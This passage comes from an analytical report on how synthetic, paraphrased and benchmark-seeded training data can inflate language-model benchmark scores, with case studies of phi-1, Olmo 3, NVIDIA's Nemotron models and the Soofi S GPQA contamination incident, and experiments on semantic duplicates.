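score_k = g_k + b_k + e_k

where g_k is the part that reflects skill in the target domain, b_k is the part that comes from resembling the benchmark, and e_k is luck. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed across versions, and developers keep the version with the highest total, each part accounts on average for a share of the winner's lead equal to its share of the total variance. With standard deviations of 2 points for skill, 1 for resemblance and 0.5 for luck, resemblance accounts for 19% of the lead. Repeating the training runs shrinks only the part due to luck.

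Niklaus and colleagues carried out such a search systematically. They compared eight rewriting prompts from earlier work with four of their own, using one generator and an average over twelve benchmarks. The four highest averages went to prompts that ask for questions with answers:

- a word problem with a worked solution: 15.31;
- a table with a question about it: 14.83;
- varied question-and-answer pairs: 14.58;
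- a list of frequently asked questions: 14.45.

A prompt for a step-by-step tutorial came next, with 14.30. None of the other seven prompts, which ask for things like a summary, a continuation or a Wikipedia-style version of the page, beat ordinary web text, which scored 13.77. In a later comparison of generators from six model families, SmolLM2 did best, mainly because of the reading test SQuAD.

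They used the winning generator and their own four formats to build a dataset of 486 billion tokens, and reported its results on the same twelve benchmarks. The table format did best, with an average score of 17.18, which was 3.41 points above web text. In an earlier run with the same generator and format, the SQuAD score was 18.72 points above that of web text. A gain that large on one of twelve benchmarks raises the average by about 1.6 points, nearly half of a 3.41-point lead. On HellaSwag, the format lowered the score from 9.25 to 7.66.

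Chance does not explain the result, since 72 repeated runs varied by less than half a point. A search for shared n-grams found no more test material in the rewritten text than in the web pages behind it, though such a search would miss reworded material. Niklaus and colleagues write that one must separate general data quality from "benchmark-format alignment". Their twelve benchmarks cannot separate the two on their own, because all twelve were used in the selection.

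The same kind of selection can happen within a single training run. A full run for *SmolLM2* (2025) cost about $250,000 in computing, too much to repeat for every data mixture. The developers instead adjusted the proportions of web, code, mathematics and instruction data by hand between stages to maximize performance.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* shows how selecting pretraining data to match some benchmarks affects performance on others. It starts from the premise that "every data selection method inherently has a target", usually an unstated one. The makers of DCLM-Baseline, for example, chose the examples for their classifier by testing candidates against benchmarks. The study made the target explicit by selecting web pages for their similarity to either ten standard benchmarks or 39 others. It then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion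 tokens of each selection.

| Training data | Average on the ten | Average on the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Pages selected for the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Pages selected for the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Selecting pages for the ten target benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1. The trade-off was larger when the target was narrower. In smaller runs, pages selected for PIQA gave the best PIQA score of any selection, 82.6%, but only 27.0% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Pages selected for MMLU gave 53.0% on MMLU.

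Leaked test items do not explain the gains. The researchers used the benchmarks' training questions as targets, and switching to the test questions changed the average score by 0.1 points. Removing pages that overlapped with test items changed the average by 0.2 points. The gains are therefore in A(P_bench), the score on fresh items like the benchmark's, and they do not carry over to every other task.

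The study also gives the best argument for selecting by score. Models trained on pages selected for the 39 benchmarks scored slightly higher than those trained on DCLM-Baseline on the ten other benchmarks, which played no part in the selection. In smaller runs, targeting up to five benchmarks barely improved scores on untargeted ones, but those scores rose steadily as more were added. A developer who selects by a large and varied set of tests therefore risks less than one who selects by two or three. The study tested only existing web pages, which resemble benchmark items only moderately. Generated text can come much closer, so selecting it by score could have a stronger effect.

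### How many items it takes

Even without selection, volume alone can produce semantic duplicates. Let p be the chance that one generated item duplicates a particular test item. If the N generated items are independent and all have the same p, the chance that at least one of them duplicates the test item is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

With p at one in a million and N at 100,000, this is 9.5%.

Topic guidance can greatly change p, the chance that a generated item duplicates a given test item. Suppose an unguided generator spreads its output evenly over 10,000 topics, and one in every 100 items on the test item's topic duplicates it. Then p is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Restricting the generator to 100 topics, including the right one, raises p to one in 10,000. Across 100,000 generated items, the chance of at least one duplicate rises from about 9.5% to 99.995%. For a benchmark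 of 250 such items, the expected number with a duplicate rises from about 24 to practically all 250.

A very broad topic list can have the opposite effect. GLAN's tree has around 19,000 subjects, and a generator that must cover all of them writes less about the topics it would otherwise produce most often. That lowers p for test items on popular topics and raises it for test items on obscure ones.

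Real generators violate the assumption that exercises are independent. If a generator writes every exercise in ten trivially different versions, 100,000 items contain only 10,000 distinct exercises. The chance of a duplicate then falls from 9.5% to 1% without topic guidance, and from near certainty to 63% with it. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 texts generated by Qwen 3 began with "Problem:". This suggests how uniform such output can be, though exercises with the same opening may still differ.

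Coverage is uneven as well. Suppose half the test items have a p of two in 10,000 and the other half have a p of zero. The average is still one in 10,000, but only half the items get a duplicate instead of nearly all, and those items have about 20 duplicates each rather than 10. For a given average p, unevenness always lowers the expected number of test items with a duplicate. That reduction is not very reassuring if the duplicated items are the standard exercises that benchmark authors also tend to choose.

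The CodeAlpaca audit gives a rough estimate of p, the chance that one generated item is a near-copy of a given test problem. If 20,000 items contain near-copies of 12.8% of the test problems, p is about seven in a million. Yang and colleagues found near-copies of only 7.9% of the problems in Evol-Instruct-Code, a similar set of 78,300 items, so p there is about one in a million. The value depends heavily on how developers generate the data. At CodeAlpaca's rate, a set the size of phi-1's 880,000 exercises would have a 99.8% chance of containing a near-copy of any given HumanEval problem, if the exercises covered the problems evenly.

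### phi-1's pruning test

Gunasekar and colleagues checked their exercises for resemblance to HumanEval. A search for shared runs of 13 words found four matches, all false alarms, so they then compared programs by the distance between their embeddings and by the similarity of their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its names and comments. They removed every exercise that was too close to a HumanEval problem and retrained the model on the rest, using four different cut-offs for syntax-tree similarity. They removed 42,500 exercises (about 5%) with the strictest definition of a match, 0.95, and 354,000 (about 40%) with the loosest, 0.8.

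At the 0.95 threshold, the 42,500 exercises matched only 71 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and the other 93 had no matches. Each matched problem had an average of at least about 600 matching exercises.

The table compares phi-1 with StarCoder, an open coding model about twelve times its size.

| Cut-off | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 with a match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
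| 0.95 | 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 0.95 | all 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| 0.8 | 116 with a match | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 0.8 | 48 without | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| 0.8 | all 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

The model retrained without 40% of its exercises still solved 45.1% of the problems, so close structural matches cannot account for most of the score. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, did not cause the gain from the exercises.

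That conclusion goes too far. phi-1 originally solved 15 more problems than StarCoder, but only six more after the heaviest pruning. Six problems are 3.7 percentage points, about the standard error of a single score on a test this small. phi-1's original lead also came entirely from problems that had a match among the exercises. At the 0.95 cut-off, it was 24 points ahead on those and two points behind on the rest. StarCoder also scored higher on the matched problems than on the rest, presumably because they are common ones, but the gap was only about half as large as phi-1's.

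Nobody trained a comparison model with 354,000 randomly chosen exercises removed, so part of the drop may come from having less data. But the drop may also understate how much the model gained from material close to HumanEval. The pruning left the synthetic textbooks untouched and could miss exercises whose solutions had a different structure, and the remaining exercises all kept HumanEval's format.

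A second check used 50 new, deliberately unusual problems from a team that had no access to the exercises. GPT-4 graded the answers and gave partial credit. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, a difference that Gunasekar and colleagues call significant. On HumanEval, phi-1 had led 51% to 34% (StarCoder's score there without a special prompt), so most of its lead disappeared on the new problems. But fine-tuning on the exercises had raised phi-1's score on the new problems from 37% to 52%, so the model had learned something that carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Some of that improvement may come from practice in completing a function from its description, because the new problems had the same format as HumanEval.

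## Few-shot prompts, paraphrased training sets and the Soofi S case

In few-shot generation, developers give the generator several finished items instead of a topic list and ask for more of the same kind. The examples show features that the developers don't have to describe, such as question length and answer format. If the examples come from a benchmark's training split, the new items will resemble the benchmark in style and difficulty as well as in subject.

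### From a few examples to a dataset

For school arithmetic, the procedure might look like this:

1. Collect seeds. Developers take a few thousand word problems with answers, often from a benchmark's training split.
2. Draw examples. A program picks four of them at random and puts them in a prompt.
3. Ask for more. The prompt ends with an instruction such as "Write five new problems like these."
4. Solve. The same model or a stronger one writes a solution to each new problem, sometimes as a short program that computes the answer.
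5. Filter. Developers remove malformed items, doubtful answers, and near-copies of the seeds or of other new items.
6. Repeat. The program draws four other examples and starts again.

Suppose the four examples all resemble the Mara item. Each begins with a first name, has about 25 words, takes two steps to solve and has a whole number as its answer. The generator might then write: "Jonas bakes 90 rolls. He keeps 18 for his family and sells the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does he sell?" The prompt included no instruction to use a first name, two steps or a whole number. If the Mara item is in the test set, the problem about Jonas is a semantic duplicate of it, even though the generator was given only training items.

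This happens because a language model predicts how a text continues, and the likeliest continuation of four similar problems is a fifth. An idealised model makes this more precise. Let θ stand for a kind of problem collection, and let x₁ to x_k be the examples in the prompt. The probability of the next item is then

P(next | x₁, …, x_k) = Σ P(next | θ) · P(θ | x₁, …, x_k)

where the sum runs over all kinds θ. Each example shifts weight towards the kinds of collection that would probably contain it.

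In a simple example with two kinds of question set, every answer in the first kind is a whole number, and half the answers in the second are. If the first kind starts with a weight of 10%, the next answer has a 55% chance of being whole. After five examples with whole-number answers, the first kind's weight rises to 78%, and the chance that the next answer is whole rises to 89%. The same reasoning applies to length, phrasing and number of steps. Real generators don't do this calculation explicitly, but it shows why a feature shared by all the examples tends to persist, while features that differ between them can still vary.

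The same mechanism limits diversity. If a generator writes 100 problems from each seed and they all use the seed's method, 7,500 seeds yield at most 7,500 methods. A test item close to one of the seeds may have dozens of near-duplicates in the dataset, while an item far from all of them has none.

Developers can add variety by mixing material from different sources. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, describes a method called InfiniByte that combines programming-contest problems with concepts from mathematics, physics and chemistry. Models write several candidate problems for each combination and select the best one, which a reasoning model then solves.

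InfiniByte has two strategies. One makes the problem harder by requiring several concepts at once. The other is to "obfuscate without really changing the original problem", which is likely to produce semantic duplicates of the seed. These duplicates are soft contamination only if the seed is a test problem rather than an ordinary practice problem, so developers need to check the seeds before generation.

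### What Olmo 3 took from benchmarks

The Olmo 3 mid-training mixture contains benchmark material in several forms. One is Flan, a collection of templated benchmark items, which makes up 5 billion tokens of the mixture, drawn from a pool of 16.8 billion. The Olmo team included Flan because it improved question-answering results in trial runs.

The developers of OLMo 2 had used the same Flan subset, which their report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), lists as already decontaminated. The newer Olmo 3 tool nevertheless found a lot of benchmark material in Flan. The reliability of a decontamination label therefore depends on how thorough the search was and which benchmarks it covered.

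To make TinyMATH, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training split. They then generated a Python solution to each new problem and two kinds of conversation about the solutions. This produced 1.14 billion tokens, nearly all of which went into the mixture. They say openly that the data was meant to improve performance on MATH.

The Olmo team also imitated the way people write benchmarks. For a dataset called Wiki-to-RCQA, they gave a generator passages from Wikipedia and asked for questions and answers. No benchmark item served as a seed, but the prompts included constraints inspired by the instructions that makers of reading-comprehension datasets give to their human annotators. In a trial run, the data raised the average on a group of question-answering tests by nearly 2 points compared with web text alone, mostly because of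 gains on the reading tests DROP, SQuAD and CoQA. The final mixture contains 3 billion tokens of this data.

Trial runs with the mathematics sources give some idea of whether seeding from a benchmark helps only on that benchmark:

| Source | Starting material | Tokens available (billions) | Gain on MATH | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMATH | MATH training problems | 1.14 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
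| Dolmino Math | several collections, including GSM8K's training split | 10.7 | 10.4 | 38.2 |
| CraneMath | mathematical web pages | 5.6 | 18.5 | 27.4 |
| MegaMatt | mathematical web pages | 3.9 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

Dolmino Math is a mostly synthetic dataset from OLMo 2, whose developers used the GSM8K test set to measure the dataset's value. Its largest part is TinyGSM-MIND, a 6.5-billion-token collection that, according to *OLMo-Detect*, was generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. TinyGSM-MIND raised GSM8K scores nearly four times as much as MATH scores, as one would expect if the developers had fitted the data to GSM8K. TinyMATH, however, raised GSM8K scores slightly more than MATH scores, so at least some of what the model learned carried over to a benchmark that had supplied no seeds.

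These comparisons are rough because each gain is measured from the model's score before the trial run, so it includes any benefit from the accompanying web text and the lower learning rate. The sources also differ in size, and a point is harder to gain on MATH, which has competition problems, than on GSM8K. CraneMath, which didn't use benchmark seeds, raised both scores more than TinyMATH did, though it had about five times as many tokens available.

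The team decontaminated against every split of every benchmark in its evaluation suite, including training splits, because for some benchmarks it also tested on training items to get a larger sample. The filter therefore deletes a MATH training problem if it appears word for word, but TinyMATH can still keep 100 new problems modelled on that problem.

### NVIDIA's benchmark-seeded data

NVIDIA has used existing questions to create training data for several generations of its Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes synthetic science and mathematics data created starting from 88,600 questions. The developers turned some of the output into multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. They also translated part of a set of variations on GSM8K problems into other languages.

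The seeds for Nemotron 3 Nano were largely web documents and existing problem collections. For one part of the data, a generator was given a scientific text and wrote a graduate-level question that could be answered without it. The same generator then answered the question without the text. This produced 4.3 million examples, or 31.7 billion tokens. The examples are close to GPQA in subject and level, although they were generated from web pages rather than benchmark questions.

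Other training examples for Nemotron 3 Nano reused prompts from public collections, with new answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. One of these collections was MathInstruct, where Yang and colleagues had found many matches for MATH test items. Reusing its questions risks carrying those matches into the new training data, even when the answers are new.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers the largest model in the family, is the clearest example of direct seeding from training splits. NVIDIA's developers generated questions from the training splits of "many public datasets" covering science, factual knowledge, common sense, logic, mathematics, code, reading and several languages. They wanted the seeds to convey each task's structure, subject, difficulty and answer format. The generated questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, often with an explanation or relevant facts added to the answer.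 The developers checked the format, removed duplicates and applied task-specific filters. They also excluded held-out test splits from generation.

To test the data, they continued training an existing base model for 100 billion tokens, with and without it:

| Benchmark | Without the seeded data | With it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Code, average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Common sense, average | 72.9 | 74.5 |
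| Mathematics, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| GPQA | 30.8 | 41.9 |

Most scores rose by less than 2 points, but GPQA rose by 11.1. GPQA has no training split, so by the developers' description it should not have supplied any seeds. The gain could come from practice on other science questions, or from practice in choosing among four options, since the starting score was only about 6 points above guessing. It could also come from seeds taken by mistake from GPQA's only split, which contains the test questions. The report does not list the source datasets, so the cause remains uncertain, but NVIDIA has published the data and outsiders can search it.

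Some of the other new datasets target particular tests. NVIDIA's developers built a group of legal datasets and tested their effect on more than 100 subtasks of LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, where the average score rose from 64.6 to 74.7. One dataset has LegalBench in its name and asks whether a contract clause is of a given type. For clause types that the generator identified poorly, the developers wrote longer instructions based on the human annotators' handbook. Another dataset asks whether a lawsuit between residents of different states meets a jurisdiction rule, and a program creates the questions by inserting names, states and legal claims into templates. The ten-point gain on LegalBench doesn't show how much the model improved at other legal work, though the datasets may be useful legal exercises.

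Other developers also train their models on such data once it is published. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes training on an earlier NVIDIA collection that includes MMLU-style questions. The developers of Soofi S used that collection as well as Olmo 3's data.

It is less clear whether training tasks for coding agents follow the same pattern, for example by imitating SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in real software. Soofi S's annealing data includes at least 11.4 billion tokens of NVIDIA data for agents and software engineering. Droste and colleagues give the sizes of these datasets but not the tasks from which NVIDIA built them, so their account doesn't show whether the data is modelled on a benchmark.

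### How GPQA got into Soofi S

Soofi S is a German-English model from a German consortium that aimed to publish enough detail for others to audit the model's training. Its annealing data included a small dataset, QA-base, which was supposed to contain paraphrased training splits of 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. Droste and colleagues compare QA-base to TinyMATH and Flan in Olmo 3 and to the benchmark-seeded data in Nemotron 3.

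Those comparisons cover different operations. Flan puts original benchmark items into templates, TinyMATH contains new problems modelled on old ones, and QA-base rewords old ones. A paraphrase of a training item is normally no closer to the test set than the item itself. A new problem can be further away, but it can also match a test item by chance.

QA-base had 143 million tokens in English and 187 million in German. The developers repeated it ten times, for a total of 3.3 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the 6.3-trillion-token annealing pool. Other sources contributed far more benchmark-derived text. The annealing pool included all of the Olmo 3 instruction pool, which contained 16.8 billion tokens of Flan, and all of the mathematics pool, which contained 1.14 billion tokens of TinyMATH.

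The mistake occurred because the pipeline paraphrased any split labeled "train". For most benchmarks, that label marks questions that developers may train on. GPQA's questions are all meant for evaluation, but they come in a single split, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The pipeline therefore paraphrased the test questions and machine-translated them into German.

People outside the project found the paraphrased questions in the dataset shortly after its release. Some were from GPQA-Diamond, the subset on which the developers had reported results. Droste and colleagues confirmed the finding by checking their pipeline and described the incident in a revised report on 22 July 2026.

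The developers then audited the source files of every benchmark in QA-base and found that the same error had affected three others: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods; BLiMP, a test of grammar; and the Inverse Scaling tasks, which look for cases where larger models do worse. All three contain only evaluation items, but these are published under the label "train" or "validation". The Soofi report had no results on these benchmarks, but the developers disclosed the problem so that nobody else would mistake a high score for skill.

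The developers withdrew the GPQA-Diamond scores in both languages and recalculated the overall averages for every model in the comparison. They also withdrew a group of results that the first version had presented as held-out, because the group included GPQA. They published a corrected QA-base and now check each split against a list based on the benchmark's original publication. Before future training runs, they will search the final data for n-gram overlap with their test suite, although this can easily miss paraphrases and will almost always miss translations.

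None of these measures undoes what the model learned from the questions, and they do not include repeating the full training run, which took about 253,000 GPU-hours. Withdrawing the scores was therefore the main remedy for Soofi S itself, while the new checks protect later models.

The incident reflects well on the consortium's openness. Outsiders found the paraphrases because the developers had published the data. The original description of QA-base mentioned only training splits, so nobody could have found the paraphrases by reading it.

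### What the training curve could have revealed

Droste and colleagues had tracked benchmark scores throughout annealing and noticed nothing unusual. GPQA-Diamond rose gradually by 11.1 points, from 32.3% to 43.4%, while HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, by 9.0. They conclude that diluted paraphrases can produce a slow rise that looks just like a real improvement.

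There was little reason to expect a sudden jump, because the developers had shuffled the annealing data evenly, which spread the GPQA paraphrases throughout the stage. Exposure to them changed suddenly only at the start of annealing, when the rest of the mixture also changed and the learning rate began to fall. Even an uncontaminated run could show a marked rise from that point.

GPQA-Diamond is also small, with 198 questions, so the rise was from 64 correct answers to 86. With a standard error of about 3.4 points on each score, a jump of three or four points between checkpoints could be mistaken for noise.

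Under the formula for memorised answers, score = c + (1 − c)p, very different amounts of memorisation could explain the model's GPQA gain. If its true ability did not improve during annealing, so that p stayed at 32.3%, it could have reached 43.4% by memorising 16% of the questions, or about 32, of which it would have answered about ten correctly anyway. If its true ability rose by 9 points, as its MMLU-STEM score did, memorising about seven questions would explain the rest of the gain.

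The curve fits both cases equally well, and it also fits a case with no contamination effect, because the model had plenty of other material that could have helped. Its developers repeated the NVIDIA dataset containing the graduate-level science questions five times in pretraining and used it again in annealing. GPQA scores also rose by 11.1 points in the NVIDIA experiment, which shows that a gain of this size can occur when developers add question-and-answer data. The experiment doesn't show what a clean Soofi S run would have scored.

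GPQA doesn't allow an internal comparison either, because the pipeline had processed the entire set and left no clean questions from the same source. If it had paraphrased only half of the questions, one could compare the gains on the two halves.

A matched pair of runs could still give an estimate. The developers could restart from the pre-annealing model and train two copies on the same mixture, one with the GPQA paraphrases and one without. Training each copy on 100 billion tokens would take about 950 GPU-hours at the original run's average speed. At its original share of 0.05%, only a sixth of QA-base would fit in a run that short. Repeating it ten times, as in the original run, would require raising its share to 3.3%, and that higher concentration might itself change the effect.

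The contamination had little effect on the ranking of leading models. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, the top score on 1 September 2026 was 95.45%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. It damaged comparisons among smaller open base models, where a few points can decide the order.

### What paraphrased training splits do to a score

If the pipeline had worked as intended, QA-base would have contained no GPQA questions. The model would still have been trained for ten rounds on the training questions of many benchmarks. That training can also raise a score, but it causes a different kind of error.

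Suppose a model would solve 60% of the problems in a benchmark and 60% in the target domain. With invented figures, the two kinds of training data might have these effects:

| Added training data | Reported score | New items from the same source | Target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| paraphrased test items | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| paraphrased training split | 68% | 68% | 62% |

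Training on paraphrased test items and training on the benchmark's training split both look like contamination and give the same reported score. A fresh set of questions from the benchmark's makers would expose only the first, because a model trained on the training split really does solve more questions of this kind. The error in that case is extrapolating from those questions to the target domain.

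Real results often mix the two effects. The filtering that lowered Olmo 3's score on DROP had removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples, from Flan and other sources, along with any test material. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the lower score could mean less memorisation or less practice on similar questions. Separating these explanations would require removing the training examples and the test material in separate runs.

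Accidental overlap between a benchmark's training and test splits makes it even harder to tell contamination from legitimate training. A generator that writes 100 variations on each MATH training problem may give the model about 100 chances to practise any test item with a close match in the training split. But Yang and colleagues found such matches for only 1.6% of the test set, so solving them all could add at most 1.6 points to the score. TinyMATH's gain was much larger, at 13.2 points, although some of the other generated problems could also duplicate test items by chance.

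The German results for Soofi S show how training on paraphrased benchmark questions can complicate a comparison between models. Soofi S has the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano, and Droste and colleagues use the pair to isolate the effect of their training data. Soofi S scored 74.0% on the German version of HellaSwag, against 66.6% for Nemotron 3 Nano, but was 1.3 points behind on the English version. The German advantage could reflect better knowledge of the language from more German text, which made up 15% of the annealing pool, as well as training on German paraphrases of benchmark questions. Because the comparison measures the effect of the whole data recipe, it cannot show how much each contributed.

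There is a reasonable case for the practice. NVIDIA's developers say they want varied tasks to build skills that transfer between tasks, and TinyMATH's gain on GSM8K suggests that some transfer occurs. However, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on semantic duplicates usually improved scores on other items in the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Paraphrased training questions are mostly less similar to test items than semantic duplicates are, so this finding does not establish how far the benefits of paraphrased questions extend.

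A developer could test this by generating data from 24 of the 25 benchmarks, measuring the gain on the one left out, and repeating this for other benchmarks. If scores on the left-out benchmarks rise about as much as they do when those benchmarks are included, the model has learned something broader than the individual tests. Otherwise, the difference estimates how much of the gain depends on training with data generated from that benchmark. GPQA could have served as one such test for Soofi S, because a correct pipeline would have left it out of the seeds.

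## Experiments on whether near-duplicates raise scores

To measure how near-duplicates affect a benchmark score, researchers add them to a model's training data and compare its scores before and after. The experiment should also include held-out items, which are benchmark items with no copy or near-copy in the training data, to show whether the gain extends beyond the duplicated items. A control benchmark, which is a second test of the same domain, shows whether the gain extends beyond the original benchmark. An early experiment from 2023 included neither held-out items nor a control benchmark.

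### Training on rephrased test sets

Yang and colleagues had a strong language model rephrase the test items of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They ran each rephrased item through a contamination check, such as n-gram overlap, and had it rephrased again if the check still flagged it. They then fine-tuned Meta's open models Llama 2 and CodeLlama on the rephrased items.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
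|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, the leading model at the time, scored 67.0 on HumanEval, so a small model could match it after training on reworded test questions.

The gain shrank as the training items became less similar to the test items. The 7B model scored 88.5 on MMLU when only the questions were reworded, 82.0 when the answer options were changed too, and 74.3 when both were translated into Chinese. On HumanEval, training on solutions in C raised the Python scores by 12 to 13 points, about a third as much as training on reworded Python did. Training on five other programming languages at once raised them by 27 to 31 points.

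These results show that a model can use a reworded test item to answer the original. They provide little evidence about ordinary training, because the rephrased items were the only fine-tuning data and, for MMLU, the models trained on them 16 times. The comparison is also slightly uneven on MMLU and GSM8K, where the original models had five worked examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned models had none.

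The bigger limitation is that the training data included a rephrased version of every test item. The 7B model could have reached its GSM8K score by memorising about 84% of the answers without getting better at arithmetic, or by learning a good deal about GSM8K problems in general. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the model on held-out items with no rephrased versions in the training data.

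### How many duplicates Olmo 3's data contains

Spiesberger and colleagues added held-out items and control benchmarks. They also searched real training data for semantic duplicates of test items, to base one experiment on the measured rate of duplicates.

They searched all the data used to turn Olmo 3's base model into an assistant, and a 1% sample of its pretraining and mid-training data. An embedding model converted each text and each test item into a vector. They compared each test item with about 350 million texts and ranked the texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower as they diverge.

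Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then labeled the closest texts as duplicates or non-duplicates, and smaller classifiers were trained on those labels to do the same. The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% to 78% of the CodeForces problems, depending on the version of the analysis. It found none for MuSR, where the best matches had a similarity of only about 0.40.

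Spiesberger and colleagues sorted a sample of the duplicate pairs by form:

| How the training text relates to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
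| different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The most common form is also the most debatable, because some pairs that the judge classed as a general problem and its special case still leave the solver with real work. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training text asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but to use it on the MBPP problem, the solver must first think of counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, which is arguably the hard part.

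To estimate the judge's error rate, Spiesberger and colleagues compared its labels with their own. The judge missed many real duplicates. On MBPP, when the test problem was part of the training problem, it labeled the pair "unrelated" 16.5% of the time. It mislabeled unrelated pairs as duplicates less often, 4.5% of the time on MBPP and never on CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplicates are probably more common than reported.

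That is right for the share of pairs that are duplicates, but less certain for the share of test items with at least one duplicate. If the judge checks 100 unrelated texts for a test item and has a 4.5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance of at least one false match is 99%. This has little effect on the MBPP result, because 90% of problems already had a duplicate when only the closest match from each dataset counted. It could affect the CodeForces result more, because only 28% of problems had a duplicate among the closest matches, and the share rose to the reported level only when the top 100 were counted. A false-match rate of 1% would give 63% of problems at least one false match among 100 candidates, and the check used 23 unrelated pairs, too few to rule out that rate.

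Using a 1% sample has the opposite effect, because it misses duplicates. If a problem has 50 duplicates in the full pretraining data, there is only about a 40% chance that the sample contains any of them. The CodeForces figure could therefore be too high or too low, but the finding that almost all simple programming exercises have duplicates looks reliable.

The search doesn't separate generated text from human writing. Duplicates turned up in web data and in the synthetic prompts used for fine-tuning. One MBPP problem on computing the volume of a sphere matched a short human-written C function that gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. Spiesberger and colleagues expect higher rates in datasets whose developers deliberately rephrase existing text.

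### Training on half a benchmark

For the main experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues divided each of three benchmarks into two halves. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on both. The duplicates differed by benchmark:

- MuSR: new murder mysteries written from the logic tree behind the original story, in some versions with changes to details that don't affect the answer.
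- ZebraLogic: the same puzzle with its clues reworded or reordered, or with its categories replaced, for example shapes for colours.
- MBPP: reworded tasks with new Python solutions, which had to pass the original tests and carried a comment above each line.

Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the training answers with step-by-step reasoning. The control benchmarks were TrueDetective for MuSR, the harder part of ARC for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. Another set of runs used training texts that had high embedding similarity to the test items but were not duplicates.

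Each range in the table covers several versions of the training data. Where a model had trained on neither half, both columns show its overall score.

| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| MuSR: similar non-duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
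| ZebraLogic: none | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| ZebraLogic: similar non-duplicates | 22.9 | 22.9 | not given |
| MBPP: none | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP: similar non-duplicates | 48.8 | 48.8 | 53.1 |

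The gain on the seen half splits into two parts:

seen − baseline = (unseen − baseline) + (seen − unseen)

The first bracket is a benchmark-wide gain, which reaches items that had no duplicate in training. The second is specific to the duplicated items.

On MuSR, the benchmark-wide gain from semantic duplicates was 20 to 22 points. The item-specific gain was about zero, meaning that a duplicate of one mystery helped the model no more with that mystery than with the others. The model had apparently learned how to handle this kind of story, in which one of two suspects is guilty and the clues concern means, motive and opportunity. A(P_bench) rose, so testing on new MuSR stories would not have revealed the training.

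The models scored higher when trained by a stronger teacher, which supports this reading. Those trained on Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning reached 86% to 88% on MuSR, where Opus 4.5 scores 91.6%. Those trained on the reasoning of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, reached 81% to 83%. The fine-tuned model learned most of its teacher's skill at one task from 125 mysteries.

The TrueDetective score hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to a related one. The unchanged score is weaker evidence against a gain on related benchmarks than it seems, because TrueDetective is hard and 28% is close to what guessing would give. If a 7B model cannot do the test at all, a modest improvement in its reasoning about mysteries might not change its score.

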